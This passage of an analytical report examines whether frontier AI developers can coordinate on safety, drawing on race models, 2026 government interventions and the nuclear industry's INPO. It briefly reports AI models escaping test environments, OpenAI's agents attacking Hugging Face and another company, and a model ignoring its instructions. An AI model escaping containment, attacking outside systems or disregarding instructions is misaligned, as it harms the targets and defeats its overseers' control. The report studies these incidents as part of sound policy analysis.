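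Larger groups were still able to agree on a text. Twenty companies accepted the Seoul commitments, and 21 signed the whole European code, which is far more detailed than the promises seven companies made in 2023. Small groups did better at work that needed trust. Six companies exchange threat information, and only two have tested each other's models. These two steps are the strongest cases for the small-number argument, because no government convened the tests and no public incident preceded either step. Both steps also required little of the companies and were easy to reverse.

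The developers' restraint owed more to the government than to their small number. In June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos model and lifted the ban on 30 June, according to NDTV. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the government then asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. This was the closest any two developers came to holding back for the same reason at about the same time, and they had no agreement with each other. Their small number still helped, because officials had to deal with only two companies.

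Incidents explain the timing of the 2026 proposals better than they explain the timing of earlier coordination. The White House commitments, the Seoul frameworks and the exchange of threat information all came before any AI agent was known to have attacked another company.

### Newcomers and open-weight models

The group of leading developers has stayed small, but its membership has changed. xAI, founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in July 2025, less than three months after OpenAI released o3, and the two models had the same index score. A company that expects a new rival every year or two has less reason to make sacrifices for an agreement with its current rivals.

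Epoch AI's scores also give a rough idea of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, both score slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, the earliest closed model with a higher score than either, which Google released in November 2025. That puts them five and seven months behind. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the true gaps could be some months shorter or longer.

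A deal among the leading American companies to withhold a dangerous ability might therefore last about six months before someone could download a model with a similar ability. It would last longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders' models, because they can't copy a model that nobody outside the company can use. Little is known about how much they depend on copying.

In Gan's model, openness can also slow the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Today's open-weight releases don't meet that condition, because they come months late and the leading companies keep most of their findings private.

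### What nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators are the usual example of an industry that learned to police itself. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but the lesson was not passed on to Three Mile Island. AI developers had a similar failure in 2026, when models got out of several test environments and the companies published what had happened only afterwards.

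The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979, and every operator of a commercial reactor joined. INPO collects reports of faults and passes on the lessons. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives can see how their plants compare, but the public cannot. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

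Some of this would suit AI companies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant proposes that developers form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, and use it to police each other, set minimum standards and share safety research. The participant thinks this would take only "a little bit of coordination", but the nuclear example suggests it would take more, because INPO worked under conditions that AI developers lack.

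Most important, a regulator could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plans were inadequate, and senior executives soon left. Pressure from other operators worked once the regulator had shut the plant. SAFA, the planned standards body for AI, would have no such regulator behind it.

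Most utilities in 1979 also had a monopoly in their own area. If one closed a reactor for repairs, its customers could not move to another utility. INPO could also use staff from other companies in its inspections without helping a competitor. An AI developer that opens its systems to a rival's engineers may lose both customers and secrets.

Finally, the operators shared one another's losses. Federal law makes all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than the plant's insurance covers, and another meltdown might have turned the public against every reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his history of the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. AI developers share some of that danger, since one disaster could bring strict laws for all of them. But Anthropic paid nothing for OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and launched new models within weeks.

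Several dozen utilities belonged to INPO, many more than there are frontier AI developers, so INPO's example is better evidence that common regulation and shared losses help coordination than that small numbers do.

### Where the models are too simple

Armstrong's model ends when one team builds the first powerful AI. Since 2023, 18 models have led Epoch AI's index, and companies that lost first place kept selling. Gan's model allows for this by treating speed as an advantage instead of a guarantee. A laboratory a full year ahead of two equal rivals has only a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize. A company that can come second and still prosper loses much less from a six-week delay than a winner-take-all model implies. Armstrong's winner-take-all assumption could become realistic later if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one.

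The companies also compete for customers, researchers, investors and political favour rather than a single prize, and a practice that slows sales may attract staff. Some of them profit from a rival's success. SpaceXAI, Google and Amazon, for example, rent computing power to Anthropic. In Armstrong's terms, these payments reduce enmity, because each supplier loses less if Anthropic wins.

Much real safety work doesn't fit the simplest race models, in which every increase in safety slows a team down. An AI model that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix GPT-6.1 Astra before selling it. Anthropic earned money from Mythos while withholding it from the public. Competition is more likely to weaken safety measures that customers don't notice, such as monitoring internal agents, protecting a model's weights and waiting before a training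 run.

Companies can also undo part of a safety measure by going faster. Gan calculates that if every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall, but only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories would race harder. Adding a common speed limit to the same safety spending would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. Because the White House Accord sets no speed limit, Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before.

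Most of these models treat a disaster as the end of the game. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and the companies could respond to them. After OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, for example, OpenAI stopped some training and repaired its systems. A model in which firms learn from accidents they survive would probably predict more caution after each accident, and perhaps less after a few quiet months.
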